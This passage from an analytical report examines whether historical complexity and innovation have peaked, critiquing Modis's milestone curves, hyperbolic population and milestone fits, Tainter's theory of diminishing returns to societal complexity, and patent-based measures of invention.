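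Modis also argues that ceilings are generally closer than they look. He says a growing process has little effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, so a trend that people already notice can grow only about 7 to 14 times further. He supports this range with American oil production and world population. In 2012 he applied the argument to Moore's law and expected transistors per processor to increase less than eightfold before growth ended in the late 2020s. His newest data point, an Intel processor, had about 3 billion transistors, which implies a ceiling below 25 billion. Nvidia's 2024 graphics chip, the B200, has about 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. Graphics chips differ from Intel processors, but his estimate was clearly too low for chips in general.

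From 2021 on, Modis relied more on physics. Entropy is a measure of disorder, or of how much information it would take to describe a system exactly, and in a closed system it never falls. Pour cream onto coffee and the two layers are easy to describe. Stir them completely and the uniform mixture is easy to describe again, though its entropy is at its highest. The complicated swirls appear in between, while entropy is rising fastest. Modis turns this into a definition, with C for complexity and S for entropy:

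C = dS/dt.

If entropy rises along an S-curve to a maximum, its rate of change must follow a bell curve.

This definition also changed what his forecast means. In 2002 the bell curve showed the complexity that each milestone added, so total complexity would keep growing, but more slowly. In the later papers the bell curve shows complexity itself and the accumulated total stands for entropy, so the same numbers now mean that complexity will fall.

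Modis concedes that the formula follows from the definitions he chose and doesn't hold in general. A system in equilibrium, for instance, would have no complexity. He also describes the world of his milestones as an open system, whereas the cup of coffee is a closed one. Even if the analogy is right, it is only a reason to expect a peak at some time, and Modis has only the milestones to estimate the date.

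Modis's last argument connects complexity to population. He fits a logistic curve to world population since 1950, and on that curve the number of people added each year peaks in 1997. Plotted by year, these additions form a bell curve that resembles the one for complexity but comes 23 to 25 years earlier, about as long as a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. More people also mean more interactions, and he cites the economist Robin Hanson's claim that a shrinking population innovates less.

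Modis says that the match does not prove causation. The match also depends on measuring population growth by the number of people added rather than as a percentage. The percentage growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, about half a century before the peak in complexity, and that lag is too long to match the time it takes to grow up.

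## Does the historical record show complexity levelling off?

The historical record does not clearly show complexity levelling off. In Theodore Modis's list of milestones, the gaps between milestones no longer shrink as fast as they once did. But his evidence for a peak depends on a few recent milestones that he largely chose and dated himself, and splitting one of them in two removes the peak. Other researchers have fitted similar lists with curves that rise to infinity in the late 2020s. A curve of the same kind matched world population for centuries, until population growth slowed about fifty years before the curve would have reached infinity.

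### How people remember history

Modis's method needs a list on which ancient and recent events of equal importance are equally likely to appear. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber doubts that people can produce one. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he lists turning points that seem to converge on about 2040. The first is the start of modern humans' spread from Africa some 40,000 years ago, and each later one is about half as far from 2040 as the one before. He then suggests that the pattern may come from how people remember and record history, giving equal space to periods that double in length the further back they lie. For example, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* suggests that events from two to four lifetimes ago get about as much space as events from the preceding period, which is twice as long.

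Such a habit would make history appear to accelerate even if it did not. Suppose writers record events from 10, 30, 90 and 270 years ago, one for each threefold increase in age. The gaps are 20, 60 and 180 years, always two-thirds of the age of the older event. The number of recorded events per year is then 1.5 divided by age, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the moment of writing. A writer in 1800 with the same habit would have found history speeding up towards 1800. If Schmidhuber is right, the milestones in older lists should cluster near the dates when those lists were written, so older lists could test his account.

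Modis raised the same possibility in 2012, despite what he calls his editor's "vehement objections". Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list beside the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. In his 2025 article, he answers this doubt by arguing that people should remember milestones of the highest rank. The six since the Renaissance largely determine his curve, and he says they are too recent for anyone to have forgotten others of the same rank. He also thinks people recognise most such milestones at once, as they did with the Internet and AI.

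This is a reasonable answer to the worry about forgetting, but it deals less well with the opposite bias. If people hesitate to rank a new invention beside the printing press until they have lived with it for decades, the most recent milestones will be missing from the list. The last gaps between milestones will then look too long, and history will seem to level off. Modis's 2025 table gives some reason for concern because it lists social media and big data under the 2023 AI milestone, though both had changed daily life years earlier.

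The way Modis sorted the dates also accounts for part of the steady acceleration in his data. Taking one milestone from each of a series of intervals that lengthen by a constant factor going back in time gives gaps that shrink at a roughly constant rate, whatever the events are. He says these intervals became the obvious choice after he had plotted the dates in several other ways, so the clusters may still be real.

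### Equal importance and the meaning of a gap

Pareto's 80/20 rule implies that the top-ranked milestones differ widely in importance, although Modis cites it to justify treating them as equally important. Under the rule, a fifth of the milestones account for four-fifths of the complexity. In a distribution with that split, the item ranked k is typically about 1/k^0.86 times the size of the largest, so the first of the top 28 milestones would be about 18 times as important as the last.

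Much smaller differences would change his result. On his 2025 dates, the Internet came 46 years after nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, and the next milestone came 28 years after the Internet. If the Internet was 40% less important than those three together, it added no more complexity than they did, and the curve is flat. If it was twice as important, it added more than three times as much, and the acceleration has resumed. His method gives no way to tell which case is correct.

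A milestone's complexity also depends on when the next one arrives. AI came ten years earlier than Modis had forecast, and he points out that this raised the complexity of the Internet milestone. By his formula it rose by more than a third, from 1/38 to 1/28, although nothing about the Internet had changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, but in the 2025 article he expects it to add slightly more. The later article contains two fits, and only one puts AI above the Internet's 1/28. Whether complexity has peaked therefore depends on which fit he uses and on when the next milestone arrives.

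An independent measure of complexity would help, but none exists for systems as varied as cells and economies. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, David LePoire of Argonne National Laboratory discusses energy use as a candidate. He writes that more complex systems tend to need more energy, yet the human brain, one of the most complex objects known, runs on about 20 watts.

### Numbering events instead of years

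Modis defends numbering the milestones instead of using years by arguing that a logistic function need not be a function of time. That is mathematically true, but his reason for expecting a logistic curve came from populations, such as rabbits, that grow and compete over time. That reasoning does not carry over to a scale on which one step lasts two billion years and another lasts 45 years.

The choice of axis also hides what his two curves mean. If importance is set to 1, the complexity that a milestone adds is simply the number of milestones per year. With n as the milestone number, his exponential is therefore approximately

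dn/dt = e^(a·n + b).

Solving this equation gives

dn/dt = 1 / (a·(t* − t)),

where t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. The test he ran in 2002 therefore compared a logistic curve with a runaway one. Ordinary exponential growth per year was not among the options.

Modis's bell curve is symmetrical around its peak, so the gaps after the peak must repeat the gaps before it in reverse order. The 2002 forecasts therefore include gaps of 508, 1,078 and eventually 10,800 years. Modis concludes that the universe is roughly halfway through its life. Only the last few data points fix the position of the peak, so his estimate of the universe's lifetime depends on the dates of recent milestones such as the transistor and the Internet.

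### What the fits can tell apart

In 2002 the logistic curve's chi-square total was 8.1 lower than the exponential's. The logistic has one more adjustable constant, which helps it fit the data, but if the exponential were correct and the margins of error were right, chance would produce an improvement this large less than 1% of the time. Taken at face value, this is good evidence against the exponential.

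The margins of error are the weak point. The two curves separate at the end of the series, where the dates came largely from Modis's own list. A cluster with a single entry has no spread of dates from which to calculate a margin of error, so Modis "arbitrarily" assigned the average error to such clusters, including milestones of the last hundred years. If the whole improvement in fit came from these points, doubling their errors would cut it from 8.1 to about 2, an improvement that would occur by chance about one time in six.

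The 2025 article fits the bell curve without comparing it with any other curve. Its R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all the values before the Renaissance are close to zero on the scale of the fit. In effect, a curve with three adjustable constants has to match five values.

### Moving one milestone

This report's own calculation tests the peak by splitting Modis's AI milestone in two while keeping his formula and his other dates. One part is dated to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led many researchers to adopt its methods. The other part stays in 2023.

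| Milestone | Years until the next (Modis) | Complexity added (Modis) | Years until the next (AI split) | Complexity added (AI split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern physics, 1903 | 46 | 0.022 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor, 1949 | 46 | 0.022 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Internet, 1995 | 28 | 0.036 | 17 | 0.059 |
| AI, 2012 | Not on the list | Not on the list | 11 | 0.091 |
| AI, 2023 | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

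The split removes the peak. An exponential in which each milestone adds about 1.7 times as much complexity as the last fits the six values since the Renaissance with an R² of about 0.98, as close as Modis's own fit. A bell curve whose peak lies in the future fits about as well.

Modis could object that AlexNet mattered mainly to researchers, while he dates milestones by their effect on society. He could also object that half of the AI milestone deserves less weight than the whole. If the 2012 event had less than about two-thirds of the Internet's importance, the Internet would again be the highest point. These objections are sensible, but they make the peak depend on judgements of importance.

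Which of the 2002 forecasts did better also depends on the date chosen for AI. Under Modis's dating, the logistic forecast of the gap between the Internet and AI was wrong by a factor of 1.4 and the exponential forecast by a factor of 2.1. If forecasts from either curve typically miss by a factor of 1.5, this result favours the logistic by about four to one. If AI is dated to 2012 instead, the gap is 17 years and the same calculation favours the exponential by about six to one.

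The exponential still fails on either date, because it puts infinitely many milestones before about 2020. But ruling out runaway growth doesn't establish that complexity has peaked, since the gaps between milestones could also stay the same length or keep shrinking slowly. By Modis's definition, complexity falls only when a gap is longer than the one before it. The last gap was 28 years, so his record cannot show a decline before 2051.

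### Other lists, other curves

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a similar list at almost the same time as Modis, without knowing of his work. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, fitted both lists with the hyperbola

milestones per year = C / (t* − t).

The date t* at which the fitted curve becomes infinite is 2029 for Modis's list, which Kurzweil also used, and 2027 for Panov's. Both fits have an R² of about 0.999.

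Korotayev writes that he had "serious doubts" about how Modis and Panov had chosen and dated their milestones. He began to take the work seriously when he found that their separately compiled lists gave nearly the same curve. The lists differ a good deal, especially between the first complex animals and the first modern humans. However, Modis and Panov presented their results only about a year apart, so they were looking back from nearly the same time. If memory causes the crowding of milestones, both lists should converge on nearly the same date.

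The high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both axes cover many powers of ten, which makes even a loose relationship appear tight. Events scattered at random on a logarithmic time scale of that length would give an R² of about 0.97. Another series, which runs forward from the Big Bang, has an R² of 0.999996, but Korotayev's paper acknowledges that its definition of the rate of change produces that curve "independent of the data".

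*Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) includes both lists, so their most recent gaps can be compared. The table uses the paper's dates, or the midpoint where Panov's list gives a range.

| Modis's 2002 list | Years until the next | Panov's list | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Rome, invention of zero | 901 | Start of the Middle Ages | 980 |
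| Renaissance | 314 | Printing, start of the modern period | 335 |
| Industrial Revolution | 125 | Mechanised industry, electricity, telegraph | 115 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 50 | No milestone | None |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 45 | Information revolution | 40 |

(The article counts Modis's dates back from 2020, though he counted from 2000, which would put the Internet in 2015. The slip does not affect the gaps.)

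After the first gap in the table, each gap between milestones on Panov's list is about a third as long as the one before, so his list shows no levelling off. Modis's list levels off because of one additional milestone around 1900. Panov counts electricity as part of the industrial change of the 1830s. Neither choice is plainly wrong, but the choice affects whether complexity seems to level off.

Panov's pattern cannot have continued, though. After his last milestone, the collapse of the communist bloc around 1990, the next ones would have come in about 2004 and 2009, with infinitely many soon afterwards. So even though his list shows no slowdown, one must have begun since, unless the acceleration was an illusion.

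Bellina and colleagues derive the hyperbola from a model in which inventions combine to make new ones. M inventions have about 2^M possible combinations, so each new invention doubles the number. If a constant share of combinations succeeds, the rate of invention grows exponentially with M and becomes infinite at a finite date. The rate becomes infinite only if the model treats time as continuous, because with separate time steps the number of inventions becomes enormous but stays finite at every date.

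LePoire prefers a curve that accelerates like a hyperbola and later slows down. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, he combines the two patterns in one equation, with y as the share of the ceiling reached:

dy/dt = k·[y·(1 − y)]².

While y is small, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage growth rate peaks when y reaches one third, before the inflection point at one half. LePoire divides history into three phases, which begin with life about 5 billion years ago, humans 5 million years ago and civilisation 5,000 years ago. Each phase has about six steps, and each step is about three times shorter than the last. But his dates are round numbers such as 500, 150 and 50 years ago, and the rounding makes the steps look more regular than they were. He also says nobody knows why each phase should have about six steps.

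The economist Robin Hanson used estimates of world economic output, which at least has a unit. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that ordinary exponentials fit two million years of output well. In one version there are three, for hunting, farming and industry, and each grew about a hundred times faster than its predecessor. This weakly suggests to him that a new mode could appear within a century, with output doubling in days. Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas (2011) treated even the number of singularities as an open question in the title of *How Many Singularities Are Near and How Will They Disrupt Human History?*

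These curves all show past acceleration, but they differ on whether a runaway, a peak or another sudden jump in growth comes next. The choice between them depends on theory and on how each author selected the data.

### The population curve that reaches infinity in 2026

World population offers a better test, because people are easier to count than milestones. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had found that population since the year 1 followed a hyperbola that becomes infinite on that date. In Korotayev's rounded version, the formula is

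N = 215,000 / (2027 − t),

where N is world population in millions and t is the year. It matches estimates from 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996.

Differentiating the formula gives dN/dt = N²/215,000, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to population. A common explanation is that more people make more inventions, which allow more people to survive. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

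| Year | Formula, in billions | Actual population, in billions | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.06 |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.02 |
| 1980 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 1.03 |
| 1990 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 1.09 |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 30.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 |

The growth rate of world population peaked at about 2.2% a year in the 1960s, according to LePoire. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, to 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Yet in 1980, more than a decade after the peak, total population was still within 3% of the formula's prediction, so comparing only the totals would have missed the break in the growth rate.

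This trend had closely fit many centuries of data, but it ended within a few years of its publication. Korotayev points out that von Foerster and his colleagues never expected an infinite population. He reads the date as meaning that the old pattern had to end before 2026, as it did. He applies the same reasoning to milestones and concludes that global development has probably been slowing for decades.

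Bellina and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that step. The date at which the formula reaches infinity depends heavily on where the data stop. Population figures up to the year 800 give a date 300 years ahead, around 1100, while figures up to about 1800 give one only about 30 years ahead, in the 1830s. Population growth did not slow down for good at either time. The date cannot forecast a slowdown, because the formula contains nothing that would cause one.

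They also argue that population and milestones follow different laws. Population grows hyperbolically, as does the number of milestones per year, but the total number of milestones grows much more slowly, as the logarithm of a hyperbola. A break in one trend is therefore poor evidence of a break in the other.

Population growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children. Food production and technology kept improving, so von Foerster's curve failed without any sign that invention had reached a ceiling. But if invention depends on the number of people, slower population growth weakens one of the forces that had been speeding invention up.

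## What does Tainter mean by diminishing returns to complexity?

A society faces diminishing returns to complexity when each new layer of officials, soldiers, specialists or rules brings less benefit than the one before. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter (1988) argues that societies solve problems by adding such layers, and become vulnerable to collapse if they keep adding them as returns fall. The theory does not predict when a society will collapse or how fast technology will progress.

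Tainter said on the podcast The Great Simplification that the idea came to him in 1983, while he was reading about how animals forage. Ecologists explained the animals' behaviour by its costs and benefits, and he realised that the same reasoning might apply to societies.

### Why solving problems gets more expensive

Tainter uses "complexity" to mean the size of a society, the number of distinct parts and roles in it, and the arrangements that hold them together. A band of hunter-gatherers has a few dozen distinct roles at most, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations. He defines collapse as a large loss of complexity within a few decades, in a society that had sustained it for more than a generation or two. This excludes the break-up of Charlemagne's short-lived empire.

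Societies respond to food shortages, invasions and unrest by appointing officials, raising armies, digging irrigation canals and training specialists. All of this takes energy, which came mainly from human labour before fossil fuels, and soldiers and officials eat food that other people have to grow. More complex societies therefore need more energy per person. Their complexity is also hard to reverse. Armies rarely shrink, and when a government writes a tax rule, lobbyists look for loopholes and officials write more rules to close them.

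Returns eventually fall because people first try the solutions that are most general and need the fewest resources. In *Social complexity and sustainability*, Tainter (2006) gives an example from farming in northern Greece, where an extra hour of work produced about 15 times as much on land that got 200 hours a year per hectare as on land that got 2,000. Returns also fell in American dairy farming between 1850 and 1910, when farmers began to produce milk in winter, fed their cows better and kept them cleaner. Each cow gave 50% more milk, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. These figures imply that the work per cow rose by about 82%, and that the additional work yielded about 61% as much milk per hour as the original work.

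### The curve of benefits

That 61% is a marginal return, the benefit from an additional unit of effort. The average return is the total benefit divided by the total effort, and it falls more slowly because it includes the productive early units. Tainter draws a curve of total benefits against complexity but puts no numbers on it. The numbers below are invented to show its shape, with each unit of complexity requiring 2 units of effort.

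| Units of complexity | Total benefit | Marginal return | Average return | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 17 | 3 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 5 | 18 | 1 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | −2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | −7 | 1.3 | −5 |

After the second unit, the marginal return falls but benefits still grow. After the fifth, the marginal return is negative, so more complexity makes the society worse off. With seven units, it gets the same benefit as with two but uses three and a half times the resources. Tainter thinks a society in this position is in serious danger of breaking apart, because its regions could do much better alone.

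He considers a society vulnerable well before then, as soon as marginal returns begin to fall. One reason is that rising costs use up the reserves that would have carried it through a bad harvest or an invasion. If a shock too large for its reserves has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, the society has about a 90% chance of getting through a century. If thinner reserves raise the yearly risk to 1%, that chance drops to 37%. The other reason is that as taxes rise and roads and frontiers decay, both peasants and nobles have less to lose if the central government falls.

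Tainter says societies don't stop at the best point, which is four units in the table, because new problems keep arising. If the soil deteriorates, for example, a society may need officials and irrigation just to supply the 2,000 calories a day that people once grew without them. This example combines two different processes. The later solution may be less effective than the earlier one, which is a movement along the curve, or the problem may have become harder, which lowers the whole curve. In the second case, the new officials may be well worth employing even though people are no better fed than before.

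### The western Roman Empire

Rome's early conquests paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. The annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state's budget to 200 million sesterces, and the conquest of Syria in 63 BC helped raise it to 340 million. But Rome could plunder a province only once, and then had to pay for its governors and garrisons for centuries. Each conquest also lengthened the frontier and took the army further from the capital. Augustus, the first emperor, ended the policy of expansion. When Trajan resumed it around AD 100, the plunder apparently did not even cover the cost of his campaigns.

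Without new plunder, emperors had to pay for emergencies out of taxes, mostly on farming, that barely covered ordinary expenses. In AD 64 Nero had to pay for a war in the east and rebuild the capital after the Great Fire. He cut the silver in the denarius, the main silver coin, from 98% to 93%, and later emperors cut it much more. A legionary's pay rose from 225 denarii a year under Augustus to 400 under Septimius Severus, who died in 211. By then the coin was only about half silver, so a soldier received roughly as much silver as before, ignoring changes in the coin's weight.

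The Empire lost its reserves in the second century. Antoninus Pius left a surplus of 675 million denarii when he died in 161. His successor, Marcus Aurelius, faced a plague that lasted about 15 years and long wars against Germanic tribes. He spent the surplus, auctioned imperial valuables, raised new taxes and debased the coinage again. Between 235 and 284, civil wars and invasions nearly ended the Empire. At least 27 men held the throne in those fifty years, and one widely used coin came to contain less than 5% silver.

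Diocletian and Constantine rescued the Empire by making its government larger and more intrusive. The army grew from just over 300,000 men before the crisis to between 500,000 and 600,000, and the bureaucracy may have doubled under Diocletian alone. The state forced sons into their fathers' occupations, bound tenant farmers to the land and made landowners pay the taxes on their neighbours' abandoned fields. By the 370s, between a third and a half of the farmland in some provinces had been abandoned.

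People at the time blamed taxes for the abandoned farmland, and Tainter largely agrees. Exhausted soil can't be the whole explanation, because farmers also left land in Egypt, where the Nile renewed the soil every year. A shortage of labour can't be either, since some owners abandoned estates that still had tenants and slaves. The provinces raided most were not always those with the most abandoned land. High taxes also left peasants too poor to raise enough children to make up for the plagues. In 476, Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

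Tainter considers the reforms a poor investment because they cost a great deal and merely preserved what Rome already had. But a defence is valuable because of the disasters it prevents. If the Empire would have fallen in the 280s without a larger army, the reforms kept it going for nearly two more centuries, which is a high return. The Roman evidence clearly shows that costs rose, but it can't show whether the last additions were worth their cost, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

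### How Byzantium simplified

The eastern half of the Empire, which historians call Byzantine, inherited the same expensive government but lasted almost a thousand years longer than the western half. It came close to falling in the seventh century. Plague had killed between a quarter and a third of the population after 541, and a 26-year war with Persia had emptied the treasury. Arab armies then conquered Syria, Palestine and Egypt, the richest provinces.

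The Byzantines could not afford to repeat Diocletian's solution. According to Tainter, they took the very rare step of deliberately simplifying their state. The government had halved military pay in 616. Around 659 it halved pay again and still could not find the money, so it gave soldiers land in return for hereditary military service. The soldiers now fed themselves, and the state needed fewer officials to collect taxes and pay the army. Military commanders took over the civil government of the provinces. Cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic.

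In Tainter's view, soldiers fought better for their own farms and families, and the state got more defence for less money. After 840 the Empire nearly doubled in size, and by the early eleventh century its frontier was back on the Danube. So falling returns don't always lead to collapse, though the recovery took most of two centuries and the Byzantines lost much of their urban and literary life in the process. The case also doesn't fit neatly with Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid loss of established complexity. Byzantium came close to that, but he treats it as a success because the state survived.

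### Energy, invention and research

A society can also escape falling returns by finding more energy, which Tainter thinks is the best way to keep growing. Rome got this energy by conquest, taking other people's harvests and labour, and industrial societies get it from fossil fuels. An important invention can have the same effect. Either one raises the curve, so that adding complexity is worthwhile again until returns begin to fall on the new curve too.

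Societies usually use the new energy to support more complexity. Tainter's main example is European warfare. Siege guns made stone castles useless in the fifteenth century, so towns built far more expensive fortifications. Siena spent so much on them that it had no money left for an army, and Florence annexed it. Several states' armies grew tenfold between 1500 and 1700, but rivals soon copied every advance, so nobody gained a lasting advantage. He argues that Europe could sustain this contest only because it drew on the produce of its colonies and later on coal and oil. He attributes that partly to luck.

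In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, Tainter (1996) extended the argument to environmental problems. He writes that over long periods, systems for solving problems become more complex and costly, until they either need ever more energy or collapse. In one of his examples, raising world food production by 34% between 1951 and 1966 took 63% more spending on tractors, 146% more on nitrate fertilisers and 300% more on pesticides. New energy sources also bring costs. Coal, for example, needed canals and railways to carry it. Societies can ignore such costs while energy is cheap because they can easily afford them.

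Tainter argues that research, which might supply new inventions and energy sources, is itself subject to diminishing returns because scientists solve the easier problems first. At 17 research laboratories, spending grew by 450% between 1950 and 1960 while research activity only doubled. He also cites the economist F. M. Scherer, who pointed out that if research spending has to grow by 4–5% a year to raise productivity by 2%, everyone must eventually become a scientist. But if research spending starts at 3% of a country's output and grows by 4.5% a year while output grows by 2%, it would take about 145 years to equal total output. Tainter later co-wrote studies that looked for the same pattern in patents, and sceptics of runaway AI have proposed a similar "complexity brake".

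### Objections to the theory

Complexity and its benefits are hard to measure. Tainter concedes that no ancient society that collapsed left the records needed for a quantitative test, so he asks only whether the theory helps make sense of three cases: Rome, the Classic Maya, and the Chaco society of the American Southwest. The British anthropologist Edmund Leach found this unconvincing in his review for the London Review of Books, *Sudden losses of complexity*. He called the sample "very non-random" and the argument circular, because Tainter defines collapse as a loss of complexity and then explains it by complexity. Leach, who had done fieldwork among the Kachin people of Burma, also complained that Tainter had misread it.

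Tainter's claim that returns fall before a collapse could be false, so the definition alone doesn't make the theory circular. But without a separate measure of returns, researchers may be tempted to infer from the collapse itself that returns must have been falling, which would make the theory impossible to disprove.

Modern statistics don't always solve this problem. Tainter reports that the productivity of American health care, which he calculates by dividing life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. If people would live to 50 with no medical spending, and each 1% of national income added two years, life expectancy would be 58 when spending was 4% and 70 when it was 10%. Tainter's index would fall from 14.5 to 7, although the last 1% added as many years as the first. Returns to medicine may well have fallen, but his index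 would show a fall even if they had not.

Collapse may also have other causes. *Introducing Collapse* (Middleton, 2017) begins with a warning from the archaeologist Mortimer Wheeler that simple explanations distort the fall of a civilisation. It also mentions a 2012 magazine article that blamed climate, now a popular explanation, for the end of Mycenaean Greece around 1200 BC. Tainter accepts that droughts, plagues and invasions happen, but he argues that complex societies regularly survive them, so we need to explain why one of them proved fatal. This is a good reply where reserves had visibly run down, as they had in Rome. It is weaker where the shock was unusually large, because a big enough disaster could destroy a society whose returns were still rising. The survival of the eastern Empire is a further difficulty, since it shows that similar institutions can lead to very different outcomes.

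Another objection is that returns can fall for a very long time without becoming negative. In the table, the fourth unit of complexity brings less than the third but still yields more than it uses. A society that stops there has diminishing returns and a healthy surplus. Tainter can answer that governments rarely know where to stop and can seldom undo what they have added, but that is a claim about politics and doesn't follow from the shape of the curve.

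Innovation may also keep raising the returns to complexity, as it has in industrial countries for two centuries. Tainter accepts this but doubts that societies can rely on it, because research gets more expensive and finding new energy sources depends partly on luck. His theory doesn't predict whether innovation will outpace rising costs, because it includes no rate for either.

### What the theory predicts

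For the same reason, the theory is almost useless for predicting dates. The horizontal axis of Tainter's curve shows complexity, not time, and he offers no way to place an existing society on it. Nero first debased the coinage in AD 64, 412 years before the last emperor in Italy fell. A Roman who recognised the danger then would have been right about the direction, but could not have known whether the end was ten years away or four hundred.

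Technical progress can stay steady despite diminishing returns if effort grows fast enough. If doubling the effort raises output by only half, for example, output still grows by about 3% a year as long as effort grows by 5% a year. Tainter's theory doesn't predict when effort will stop growing fast enough to prevent a slowdown, but it does predict that a steady rate of progress will take a growing share of a society's resources unless new energy or better methods make up the difference.

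### Two meanings of complexity

In Tainter's account, a society needs resources to sustain complexity, and one could in principle measure part of that complexity by counting occupations or officials. The complexity that Modis infers from the gaps between milestones is closer to a measure of novelty.

Tainter and Modis mean very different things by complexity, as the late Roman Empire shows. Diocletian's reforms added greatly to complexity in Tainter's sense but do not appear among Modis's milestones. The fall of Rome is Tainter's main example of complexity being lost, yet it is part of a milestone on Modis's 2002 list, so by his formula it added complexity. Evidence that one kind of complexity has peaked is therefore not evidence that the other has. If milestones become rarer after 2023, as Modis expects, governments and companies could still keep adding roles and rules, and the costs that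 concern Tainter would keep rising.

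## Is invention getting harder, and does that slow progress?

By most measures invention has become harder, in the sense that the same percentage improvement takes more research than it used to. Progress has slowed much less, because companies and governments have kept paying for more research. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. If research effort stops growing, progress slows, but it levels off only if effort dwindles away or the technology reaches a hard limit.

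### What patents show

Tainter's claim that research suffers from diminishing returns led him to study patents. In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) used US Patent and Trademark Office records to ask whether innovation will stay as productive as it has been, and concluded that optimism about this "may be unwarranted". Gilbert reports in *The End of Invention?* that Tainter and his colleagues examined three million patents from the United States and abroad. In the mid-1970s, individuals or small groups commonly applied for patents. Since then, teams have grown much larger and patents per inventor have fallen steeply.

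The fall in patents per inventor partly reflects the growth in team size. Suppose 100 inventors work alone and each patents one invention a year. If they work in pairs instead, and each pair patents one invention a year, they get 50 patents, or half a patent per inventor. Larger teams therefore lower the number of patents per inventor unless they work faster or take on more projects. Inventors may need larger teams because problems have become harder, but patents per inventor can't show whether a patent from a team of four is worth more than one from a lone inventor.

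Researchers use patents to measure innovation largely because they are easy to count. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 11 of the 15 most relevant articles on innovation that *Management Science* had published since 2010 used them. But a patent on a minor change to a bottle cap counts as much as one on a new drug.

Two of Tainter's co-authors, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, also worked on *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn et al., 2015), which gives a less bleak picture of the patent record. It treats each invention as a combination of the Patent Office's technology codes. About 40% of patents since 1790 refine an earlier invention and have the same combination of codes (Santa Fe Institute, *The language of invention*, 2015). The number of codes grew exponentially until 1870 and more slowly afterwards, but inventors kept up the flow of patents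 by combining existing technologies in new ways.

As in Bellina and colleagues' model, combinations multiply much faster than the technologies that go into them. A thousand technology codes can form 499,500 pairs, so inventors can run short of new basic technologies long before they run short of combinations. But we can't tell from a count of patents how many of those combinations are useful.

### Did innovation peak in 1873?

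Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, put the peak of innovation in the nineteenth century. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. The resulting rate was highest in the decade around 1845, and the bell-shaped curve he fitted to it peaks in 1873. He then multiplied the curve by population and added up all years, past and future, to calculate an "economic limit of technology". By his estimate, the world had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

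Huebner's rate measures innovations per person, so it can fall while technology advances faster. World population grew 3.8-fold during the twentieth century, so the annual number of innovations had to grow 3.8-fold to keep the rate level. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. On his fitted curve, the rate falls from about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873 to 6 in 2000. Over the same period, the total number of events per year rises from about 21 to a peak of about 41 around 1980, then falls to about 36.

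The limit depends on his choice of a bell curve, which must fall towards zero. He compared it only with a model in which the rate rises exponentially. If the rate instead settled at, say, five events per billion people, there would be no limit.

Huebner's second series, American patents per head, peaks in 1916. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, noted that it fell by half between 1915 and 1985 but had recovered to 75% by 1999. The futurist John Smart used newer figures and found patents per head back at 95% of their peak. (A discussion started by the forum user stbalbach (2005), in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, quotes his review.) A series that halves and then nearly recovers does not look much like a bell curve. The recovery is no clear proof of more invention either, because patent law changed a good deal over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute points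 out in *Are we innovating less?*

Smart also suggested that people who already have good housing and transport care less about new technology in those areas and turn to entertainment, status and social life, where innovations are harder to count. Modis took a middle position, according to the blog post *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005). He agreed with Huebner that exponential change could not last, but expected a long, slow decline that mirrors the rise. Modis and Huebner both fitted bell curves to lists of historical events, but Modis's peak of about 1990 came 117 years after Huebner's.

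Huebner's series has some support from a second list. The Adam Smith Institute cites a comparison that found a correlation of 0.865 between his series and one from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. However, Murray's book stops at 1950, and historians may share habits in choosing which events to record.

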